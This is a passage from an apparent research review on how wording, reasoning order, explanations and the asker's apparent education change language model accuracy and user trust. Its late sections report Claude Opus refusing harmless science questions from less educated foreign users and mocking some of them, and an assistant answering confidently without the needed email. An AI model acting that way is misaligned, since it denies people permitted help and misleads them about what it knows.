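Indirect phrasing is the only marked style that lowered the score significantly on all three benchmarks. The losses are hard to compare between columns because the benchmarks count success differently. A ToolTalk conversation has about four user messages, and it counts as failed if the model fails on any of them. If failures were independent, a fall in the success rate from 52% to 30% of conversations would correspond to a fall from about 85% to 74% of messages.

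Indirect phrasing also lowered the scores of the other two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6, which Chen and colleagues ran on two of the benchmarks. On ToolTalk, GPT-5.4 mini lost 19.7 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 14.3. On EnronQA, they lost 3.2 and 1.5 points respectively. All of these losses were significant except Kimi K2.6's on EnronQA. Formal requests lowered GPT-5.4 mini's ToolTalk score by 16.7 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.5, though the smaller drop was not significant.

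Eleven of the twelve control results showed no significant change, as expected. The exception was a 9-point loss on ToolTalk from concise requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that shortening an already terse instruction is not a neutral change. That is reasonable, but it weakens some of the other ToolTalk findings. The losses from non-grammatical requests and Singapore English are about the same size, so they may partly reflect an effect that any rewrite can have.

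On EnronQA, all four dialects lowered scores by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.9 points. The effects varied much more for agents. On ToolTalk, Black South African English made no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's score but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 18.0 points, so the results don't show which dialect fares worst in general. The program inserted dialect features at the highest density that the documentation supports. Chen and colleagues call this a deliberate worst case, and it would overstate the loss for a typical speaker.

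### Lost emails and missing actions

Verbose requests and indirect requests fail for different reasons. On EnronQA, the model can answer only if the search program finds the right email. Chen and colleagues tried three search programs, including BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks emails by the words they share with the request. If the user adds remarks about a busy morning, emails about busy mornings move up the list.

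With BM25, verbose requests lowered the share of searches that found the right email by 28 points and GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy by 26 points. When BM25 had found the right email from the original request, it found it again 95.7% of the time if the rewrite was up to about 2.4 times as long, but only 44.6% of the time if the rewrite was more than about 3.5 times as long.

SPLADE, a search program that has learned which words matter, found the right email almost as often as before, and accuracy fell by only 3 points. The results in the table above use SPLADE. A talkative user could therefore find an assistant nearly useless or perfectly good depending on its search program, even if the language model is the same. The user might not notice the cause. In 237 cases across the style conditions, SPLADE failed to supply the right email, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave a confident answer anyway in 176 of them.

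Indirect questions lowered accuracy mostly after the search. SPLADE's search success fell by 1.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.2. The researchers examined 44 answers that a style rewrite had turned from right to wrong even though the model had the right email. Of these, 19 contained something the email did not support, 4 were the wrong kind of answer, such as a name in place of a time, and 2 wrongly reported that the information was missing. Another 9 were marked wrong only because the reference answer was faulty or the grading was too strict.

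Agents tended to leave work undone. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that GPT-5.6 Terra made fell by 11.3 points with indirect requests and 10.3 with formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, formal requests raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase about as large as the whole loss in accuracy.

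It is less clear why indirect requests lowered accuracy on WorkBench. The agent made at least one tool call in 98.5% of tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that its calls matched the expected ones less closely, by 8.4 points on a combined measure of missing and surplus calls. But casual requests lowered the same measure by 14.8 points and accuracy by only 0.4 points. The measure evidently drops for reasons that have little to do with success, so its drop can't explain the loss of accuracy from indirect requests.

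The effect of formal requests may partly come from how the experimenters produced them. Their published instructions to the rewriting model describe every request as a question about an email, and suggest openings such as "I wanted to check..." and "I am trying to confirm...". An opening like this before a command could suggest that the user wants something verified before the agent acts. An agent that replied "Shall I forward it?" would fail the task because it left the records unchanged, although many users would find the reply sensible. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for agents that did nothing when asked politely.

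### How much weight the email results can bear

The requests are synthetic, so they show the effect of indirect wording but not how often users write that way. If one request in ten were a hint and the rest resembled the original ToolTalk messages, the average loss would be about 2.2 points, compared with 22 points for a user who always hints.

The agent benchmarks are small. The ToolTalk comparison has 49 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for the indirect loss runs from 10.9 to 35.4 points. For WorkBench, the interval runs from 4.1 to 17.8 points.

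The p-values are also not corrected for the number of tests. GPT-5.6 Terra's results include 42 comparisons, and about two would fall below 0.05 by chance if wording had no effect. Sixteen did, so wording clearly has some effect, but results just under 0.05 are weak evidence. A strict correction would divide 0.05 by 42, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0012. The losses from indirect and formal wording on ToolTalk would still pass, but the losses from indirect wording on EnronQA (p = 0.007) and WorkBench (p = 0.002) would not. The better evidence that indirect wording lowers scores is that it did so for every model on every benchmark tested.

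WorkBench has a more specific problem. Only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed the gates, mainly because hiding the command often removed the detail that identified the record to change. Yet the results table lists 90 tasks for this condition. If the comparison includes the 26 rejected rewrites, part of the 10.7-point loss comes from missing information rather than wording. If the original requests replaced them, the true effect of indirect wording is larger than 10.7 points.

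### Questions and statements

An older, narrower experiment compared questions with statements. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models problems, each with a proposed answer. One version asked whether the answer was, say, 42, and the other stated that it was 42. Both then offered the choice "True or False". The researchers ran the tests in late 2024 on 300 school arithmetic problems and 300 short deduction problems. They report the following differences when the proposed answer was correct.

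| Model | Arithmetic, statement instead of question | Deduction, statement instead of question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.7 points | −11.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 | +1.3 points | +50.7 points |
| Gemma 7B | −5.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B | +4.7 points | +1.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +7.7 points | +11.7 points |

Statements did better in seven of the ten comparisons, but mostly by small amounts, and the largest difference was for a model that was already old, so neither form is better in general.

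The table also doesn't distinguish skill from a habit of agreeing. Gemma answered 98.3% of the arithmetic questions correctly when the proposed answer was right, but only 10.0% when it was wrong, because it accepted nearly everything. GPT-3.5 tended to disagree on the deduction questions, with 16.3% correct when the right response was "True" and 92.7% when it was "False". With statements, those figures were 67.0% and 87.3%, which raised its average from about 54% to 77%. In this case, the statements did more than reduce the tendency to disagree.

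Song and colleagues also replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No" in the arithmetic questions, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.7% to 49.0%. The drop disappeared when the prompt told the model to solve the problem first. These models often chose an answer before working anything out, which probably made them unusually sensitive to small changes. The results are weak evidence about current models that reason before they answer.

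### When the scoring is too rigid

Much of the worry about wording comes from the effects of even smaller changes, to formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording of prompts the same and varied the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering. With ten random formats for each task, the typical gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap they found with LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

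Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two common ways. One takes the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would write something else. The other requires the reply to begin with the expected answer, so "The answer is B" is marked wrong even when B is correct. Under either method, a change of format can lower the model's score even though its ability is unchanged.

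Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of scoring caused much of the sensitivity that earlier work reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself. They then compared rigid scoring with a second model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

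This is good evidence that rigid scoring can create the appearance of sensitivity, but it does not show that every answer stays the same. Hua and colleagues had people mark 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions were right every time or wrong every time. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. The averages were steady because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

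Later work with better grading supports both points. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on checked paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the most common grade across the paraphrases differed from the grade on the original wording. Grades on the factual questions include "not attempted", so some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. For example, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of the questions in one factual benchmark. It got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority across paraphrases, so at most 15.9% of the questions could have changed between correct and not correct.

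On school arithmetic, all 13 models scored lower on average with the paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Since every model did worse, the drop is unlikely to be noise. The models may have seen the original wording in training. A few paraphrases may also have changed the question. When people in this study checked whether the paraphrases were equivalent to the originals, agreement was 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark.

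*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range, an average gap of 74.7 points between best-case and worst-case accuracy for eight open models. Each problem had about 20 versions. The best case counts a problem as solved if the model solves at least one version, while the worst case requires it to solve all of them. The gap therefore doesn't measure the difference between a good prompt and a bad one. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 20 only 36% of the time.

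Their results for single rewrites are more useful. Adding blank space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of questions did so for 48.9%. Thakur and colleagues used a model to judge the answers, so rigid matching doesn't explain these changes. But no person checked the judge or the rewrites, and some rewrites changed more than the wording by removing content or adding ambiguity. The eight models are also small. There is a little evidence that averages are steadier for newer models. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored facts about a user, compared original and paraphrased versions of 50 items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one part went from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 68% to 76%.

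The scoring objection is weaker against the email results for agents. ToolTalk and WorkBench check what the agent did, so the phrasing of its reply can't lower its score. WorkBench is strict about details, but any reasonable scoring would fail an agent that was asked to forward an email and never called a tool.

### Why a hint may cost more than a casual tone

The effect of wording seems to depend on the setting. Kim and colleagues found no clear effect when they rewrote full bug reports in a casual style, but email agents scored 10 to 20 points lower when a hint replaced a request.

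The most plausible explanation is that only some of these rewrites keep an explicit request. In "Pls fix parse_date", the user is sloppy but still asks for a repair. In "Tom still hasn't seen Maria's latest email about the budget", the user asks for nothing, and the agent has to work out that the user wants the email forwarded. The results for the email study's own casual requests mostly fit this explanation. Those requests caused no significant loss on the agent benchmarks for any model in that study. On EnronQA they lowered scores slightly, with significant losses of 3.0 to 3.3 points in three of the nine combinations of model and search program, none of which used SPLADE.

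The setting probably also matters. A coding agent given the project's files and the remark "parse_date crashes on an empty string" has one obvious job. An email agent with 26 tools could forward the message, write to Tom, or treat the remark as information that needs no action. This would also explain why hints lowered performance so little on EnronQA, where the model's only job was to answer.

Chen and colleagues found some grammatical evidence by counting how often a rewritten request kept the original's main verb, such as "forward". On ToolTalk, 5% of indirect versions kept it, compared with 55% of casual ones. But keeping the verb did not always go with a smaller drop in score. On WorkBench, verbose requests kept it slightly less often than formal ones (14.4% and 15.5%), yet they lowered scores by only 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 for formal ones.

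No single experiment has tested this interpretation. The bug-report and email experiments used different models, tools and scoring, and nobody gave the coding agents hints. A direct test could write each bug report as a plain command, a casual command and a hint, stating the desired behaviour in all three. If explicitness is what matters, agents should do about as well with the casual command as with the plain one, and worse with the hint. If they do equally well with the hint, the setting is probably making up for the missing command.

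## Asking for an answer or asking for an explanation

The colleague who asked "Why does parse_date crash on an empty string?" wanted an explanation. Asking a model for an explanation can change whether its answer is right, and it can also change how strongly the reader believes the answer. These two effects are easy to confuse. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Why the order of reasoning and answer matters

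A model adds each token it writes to its own input, so explaining its reasoning can change its answer only if the explanation comes first.

In one made-up problem, a teacher has 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 to each of 26 pupils. How many pencils are left? The right answer is 84 − 78 = 6.

If the prompt requires the answer first, the model has to give a number before it has written out the intermediate results, 84 and 78. Suppose it writes 8. The explanation that follows can't change that answer, but it may contain a mistake that fits it ("26 × 3 = 76, and 84 − 76 = 8"), or it may reach 6 and contradict it.

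If the prompt asks for the working first, the model writes "7 × 12 = 84" and "26 × 3 = 78", leaving only an easy subtraction, 84 − 78. The answer then comes from P(answer | question, reasoning) instead of P(answer | question). But an error in the working can also make the answer wrong, so if the model writes "26 × 3 = 76", it will probably answer 8, even if it would have guessed 6 immediately.

Andrew Ng's *The Hidden Value of Deep Technical Knowledge* uses the same argument to recommend "explain, then answer" over "answer, then explain". *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that doesn't reason by default. The model got the same problems with two prompts that both required reasoning and an answer, but in opposite orders. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it did much worse when the answer had to come first,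 getting only about 23% right. The paper describes this as a relative drop of 67%, which would put the reasoning-first score near 70%, but its chart seems to show a drop of 67 percentage points, which would put that score near 90%.

An instruction to explain can affect an answer even when the explanation comes second, because the instruction is in the input from the start. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models for opinions on affordable housing. When a model chose first and explained afterwards, its choice matched the one it gave without any explanation in 96.4% of cases for Qwen, 98.6% for Gemma and 79.4% for Phi. Phi's changes must have come from the altered prompt or random variation, since the explanation came after the choice. When the explanation came first, agreement fell to 79.4% for Qwen, 64.7% for Gemma and 70.3% for Phi. These figures show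 that the order affects choices, but they can't show whether it improves them, because opinions have no correct answer.

Even when a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning doesn't always decide the answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes experiments in which models gave plausible reasons for answers that depended on cues the reasons never mentioned. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which models were made to answer early. On tasks that mostly need knowledge, the answer was often settled before the reasoning began. The text of an explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model got its answer.

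The argument also applies only to models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models draft a whole passage and settle on its words in stages, often the most certain ones first. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, one such model, LLaDA, scored about 55% on GSM8K whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. But *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that these models can settle on an answer before they finish the reasoning printed above it.

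### From an instruction to a default

Asking a model to write out intermediate steps is called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 by putting worked examples in the prompt (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*). Kojima and colleagues soon found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce much of the same effect.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that writing out the steps brought large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. This fits the pencil problem, where the model needs the intermediate results, whereas a model recalling a capital city has nothing comparable to write down first.

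Some early results went the other way. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) had GPT-4 label documents and cite evidence for each label. The order made a significant difference on three of the datasets, and GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it gave the label first. For Gemini 1.5, the order made no significant difference. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's scores with people's judgements about robots. GPT-4 often did not follow the instruction "Let's think step-by-step", sometimes giving its reasons after the score or giving none at all. With a firmer instruction, it gave its reasons before the score, but its scores then matched people's judgements less well than with no such instruction.

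Developers have since built the technique into the models. *Exstill* (2026) traces the change from the prompts of 2022 to o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, in 2024, and then to open models that now do so by default. Such a model writes its reasoning before the visible reply, so the reply can begin with the answer and still depend on reasoning. Whether the user asks for the answer or the explanation first should then matter much less. It could matter again if the user turns reasoning off, or if the product sends the request to a faster model, as GPT-5 did with requests it classed as simple.

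### What the instruction still adds

Ge and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics problems, with and without the added sentence "Let's think step by step". With the sentence, accuracy rose in 28 of the 42 comparisons, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 7. The table shows results on four of the six sets for the five models that DeepSeek released. Each cell gives the score without the sentence, then the score with it.

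| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (harder problems) | AMC 2023 (contest) | AIME 2024 (hard contest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.7% → 32.8% | 14.4% → 37.7% | 10.0% → 30.0% | 3.3% → 3.3% |
| 7 billion | 35.7% → 69.6% | 29.4% → 65.8% | 17.5% → 42.5% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| 8 billion | 78.2% → 79.4% | 64.3% → 68.4% | 62.5% → 52.5% | 36.7% → 3.3% |
| 14 billion | 82.9% → 82.2% | 35.3% → 61.5% | 15.0% → 37.5% | 6.7% → 13.3% |
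| 32 billion | 82.7% → 92.0% | 42.3% → 75.6% | 20.0% → 55.0% | 10.0% → 13.3% |

Some of these gains are very large, but the baselines look odd. With the bare problems, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the one four times its size by 22 points on MATH, probably because many replies contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. The added sentence therefore probably helped largely by getting these models to reason, which they were supposed to do already. That is quite different from improving a model that has already thought the problem through. The sentence could also make results much worse. On AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 11 correct answers out of 30 to one.

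The evidence that the instruction harms reasoning models is also weaker than it may appear. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) warns against giving it to these models, citing a loss of up to 36.3% for o1-preview on tasks from cognitive psychology. But that figure compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure the instruction's effect. It does suggest that reasoning can hurt performance on some tasks. Research reviewed in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) similarly found that reasoning made models worse at following instructions and added only 2 to 11 points on questions that contain a false assumption.

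It is hard to tell from this evidence whether a sentence in the prompt still improves the strongest current models, since all the models that Ge and colleagues tested are small and date from early 2025 or before. My best guess, based only on the mechanism, is that the sentence adds little when a model already reasons without it.

*Exstill* notes that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output and that each one adds to the user's wait. At 50 tokens per second, 1,000 extra tokens would take 20 seconds. Adding to the prompt doesn't always lengthen the reasoning, though. Given bare AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 second thoughts per problem, such as "Wait, ...". With worked examples in the prompt, the average fell to fewer than 3, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%.

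### How explanations affect readers' confidence

An experiment must keep the answer fixed to isolate how an explanation affects the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by first getting the model's answer, then prompting the model again to explain it. The paper was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

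The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions, which GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered, or trivia questions, which a version of GPT-4o answered. In one experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the other, 179 people read explanations that varied in two ways:

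- The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure").
- The length was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or a bare statement of the answer and the confidence (9 words).

The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, which users don't normally see. They compared people with models on two measures. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

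People did worse than the models' own probabilities on both calibration and discrimination. With ordinary explanations, people's discrimination was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. Some of that overconfidence may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. With the same level of trust, people would have been less overconfident on easier questions.

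Length alone raised people's trust, which was highest for long explanations, lower for short ones and lowest for bare statements. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Wording also had a strong effect, which could be useful. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the stated confidence matched the model's own, both gaps narrowed. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, not a test of a working product, and it didn't make the participants' own answers more accurate.

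Later studies with different designs mostly agree that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People who got an explanation were also less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

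| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

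Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their results only partly support this. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by about 5, so participants' judgements got slightly better overall. Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 5-point rise represents about five judgements. Presenting arguments on both sides was the only condition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. This is the most promising result, but it needs a larger study.

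Explanations can also improve people's answers. In a small study in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, which raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These results don't really conflict, because if a model is usually right, a reader who becomes more willing to follow it will usually do better, but will do worse when it is wrong.

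### Why an explanation is harder to fail

The colleague who asked for a repair finds out quickly whether it worked, because the import job either runs or fails. But the one who asked why the function crashes gets a few paragraphs of explanation, and he may not find out whether they are correct. Many explanations would be acceptable, and one with a small mistake may still be useful.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an explanation makes five separate claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the reader notices any given mistake 30% of the time. About 23% of explanations will contain a mistake, but the reader will notice one in only about 7% of all explanations. Now suppose the same model gives a single checkable answer that is right 90% of the time. A user who always checks will see it fail 10% of the time. The explanations contain mistakes more than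 twice as often as the single answers do, but the reader sees fewer failures.

A model may also be better at explaining than at doing. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples they were given, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and, when asked, replied that the verse didn't rhyme.

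If a person can define a concept well, that is decent evidence that they can use it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which good questions catch. Models can fail in ways that no person would, so the same inference is unsafe for them, though people seem to make it anyway. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people who see a model do one thing well form beliefs about what else it can do, much as they would with a friend. The seven models Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and the size of the gap between defining a concept and using it may well have changed. DeepSeek-R1, the only one trained to reason at length, did not do clearly better than the rest.

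Experiments have found that longer explanations raise readers' confidence, that readers are poor at spotting wrong answers they can't check, and that models have explained concepts they could not reliably use. It is an inference that people who habitually ask for explanations therefore think better of a model than people who ask for code, since none of these studies compared the two groups' opinions. The better opinion might also be partly deserved, if those people need explanations and the model explains well.

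A user can make an explanation easier to check by also asking for predictions. For parse_date, the user could ask which line raises the error and what the function does with an empty string, a single space and "32 October 2026". Running the function on those three inputs takes a minute, and there is a good chance that a fluent but mistaken explanation of the crash would come with at least one wrong prediction.

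## How answers change with the apparent expertise of the asker

A request also gives clues about its author. A programmer might write "parse_date raises an exception on empty input", while a beginner might report the same fault as "My date thing breaks when there's nothing in it, sorry, I'm new to this". One hypothesis is that a model infers from such clues who is asking and adjusts the level, and perhaps the accuracy, of its answer to match. If so, an expert and a beginner could form different opinions of a model after asking it the same thing.

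The simplest explanation for why a model might answer experts and beginners differently is that it imitates its training text. In that text, specialists mostly get specialist replies, while beginners on public forums get simpler ones, probably with more mistakes. A model that continues a conversation in the most likely way would reproduce this pattern even if no one intended it.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of replies, and a rater who doesn't know a subject may prefer a false answer that confirms what they already believe. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) suggests this as a partial explanation of its results. But unless the training prompts carried some sign of how much the rater knew, the model would learn to give such answers to all users equally, whatever their expertise.

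The model may also simplify an answer to suit the asker without making it wrong. A beginner may prefer "it gives back Python's value for 'nothing here'" to "it returns None". In *ExPerT* (2026), participants were significantly more satisfied with answers fitted to their stated expertise than with ordinary ones. But a simplified answer can leave out something useful, such as a warning that a string containing only a space also crashes the function.

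If a model scores lower on a multiple-choice exam when the asker seems uneducated, simpler explanations are probably not the cause. Simplifying an explanation should not change which option the model picks.

### What a model picks up about the asker

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for signs of this inference inside three small open models, two from the Gemma 2 family and Llama 3 8B. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They recorded these for sentences that an expert might write ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and for sentences from a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"), and subtracted one average from the other:

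e = average activations for expert sentences − average activations for novice sentences

The expertise score of a request measures how far its activations, h, point in that direction: E = h · e / ‖e‖.

They then gave the models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, each followed by a sentence such as "For reference, I am a nurse." For nearly all occupations, the score was higher when the stated profession matched the question. It was also higher for adults than for children and, in two of the three models, higher for college graduates than for people who never attended college.

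To test whether this direction affects the answers, Fuentes and Mueller added e to the activations while the models were responding. This raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting e lowered it. They measured reading level with two standard formulas based on sentence length, syllables and uncommon words.

The expert sentences may be more formal, in which case e would partly capture formality. A second test provides some evidence against this. The models read résumés and decided whether to hire each candidate. Adding e raised the smallest Gemma model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. However, Llama 3 often gave rejected candidates higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score does not reliably measure perceived competence in every model.

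The reading formulas don't measure accuracy. Suppose a model explains that parse_date crashes because the text has no month, when the real reason is that it has no year. The formulas would give this explanation the same score as the correct one, since "month" and "year" are both common words with one syllable.

Models also judge expertise poorly from a single message. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) found that their judgements often changed when the same test was repeated, and points out that anyone can copy a question full of jargon from the web. Similarly, a beginner who pastes forty lines of error output may look like an expert. Models may assume too much expertise more often than too little. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that the replies assumed more expertise than the user showed in 57.4% of them and less in 4.23%.

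### Accuracy for educated and uneducated users

A 2022 experiment at Anthropic drew attention to the claim that a model's accuracy depends on the user. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They concluded that models gave less accurate answers when the user seemed less able to judge them, and called this sandbagging. The word now usually refers to a model hiding its ability from testers.

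Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the 2022 experiment used only one dataset and no publicly available models, and that its reported results did not include the models' performance without a biography. Without that baseline, a gap between the two users could mean that the educated user's biography improved the answers rather than that the uneducated user's biography made them worse.

Their own study at MIT included the baseline. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 1,000 school science questions from SciQ. All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA when the biography described a less educated user. But the biographies differed in much more than education. One described a Harvard neuroscientist who plays the violin, and another a Texan who writes "ain't" and whittles wood. The wording could account for part of the gap, since dialect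 features alone lowered email assistants' scores by a few points.

For a smaller, more informative comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and identical hobbies.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
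| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

The asker's biography had no significant effect on GPT-4. Llama 3 seems to respond mostly to the presence of a biography, not its content. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by at least 11 points, and the educated American got worse answers than the American with little education. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 did best for the Iranian with little education.

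Only Claude Opus fits the hypothesis well. On both tests, its scores were about 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one. For the Iranian users, the gap between education levels was 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ, so the large losses depended on low education and foreign origin together.

Refusals explain some of this. The study counts a refusal as a failure to give the correct answer, and across its experiments Claude Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. One SciQ question asks which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. Claude answered "nuclear" without a biography, but told a Russian villager that it was not comfortable discussing explosives. This refusal doesn't help the villager, but it doesn't mislead him as a wrong answer would.

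Some of Claude's replies also look like role-play. It responded to one biology question by saying that the subject had not been a priority for "us country folk". The prompt placed the biography above the question with no instruction about how to use it, so Claude may have taken it as the character it should play. Such imitation might largely disappear in a product that clearly labels the biography as the user's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues classified 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users as condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users.

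Another study, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), found no effect of education. It tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, on 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was about 1% lower with a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user than with no biography, and the "very uneducated" user got very slightly better answers than the "very educated" one.

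The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vaugrante and colleagues did not use TruthfulQA, and many reasoning problems have no popular misconception that a model could repeat to please the user. They also let their models reason before answering, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues told theirs to reply with just an answer choice. Finally, the test by Vaugrante and colleagues could have missed a small effect in a single model. With 750 tasks and accuracy around 84%, which their statistics imply, two conditions would have to differ by nearly 4 percentage points to reach significance, so Claude's 2.4-point loss for the less educated American would not have been significant.

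It seems most likely that a user's stated education had little effect on the accuracy of most 2024 models, and that Claude Opus did much worse for certain users whose biographies were caricatures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the caricatures may exaggerate their results.

### Typing errors and tone in medical questions

People rarely describe their background when they ask a question, but many make typing errors. Medical researchers have tested whether such details affect advice when the clinical facts stay the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that language models were more sensitive than clinicians to the patient's gender and the style of the language when recommending treatment.

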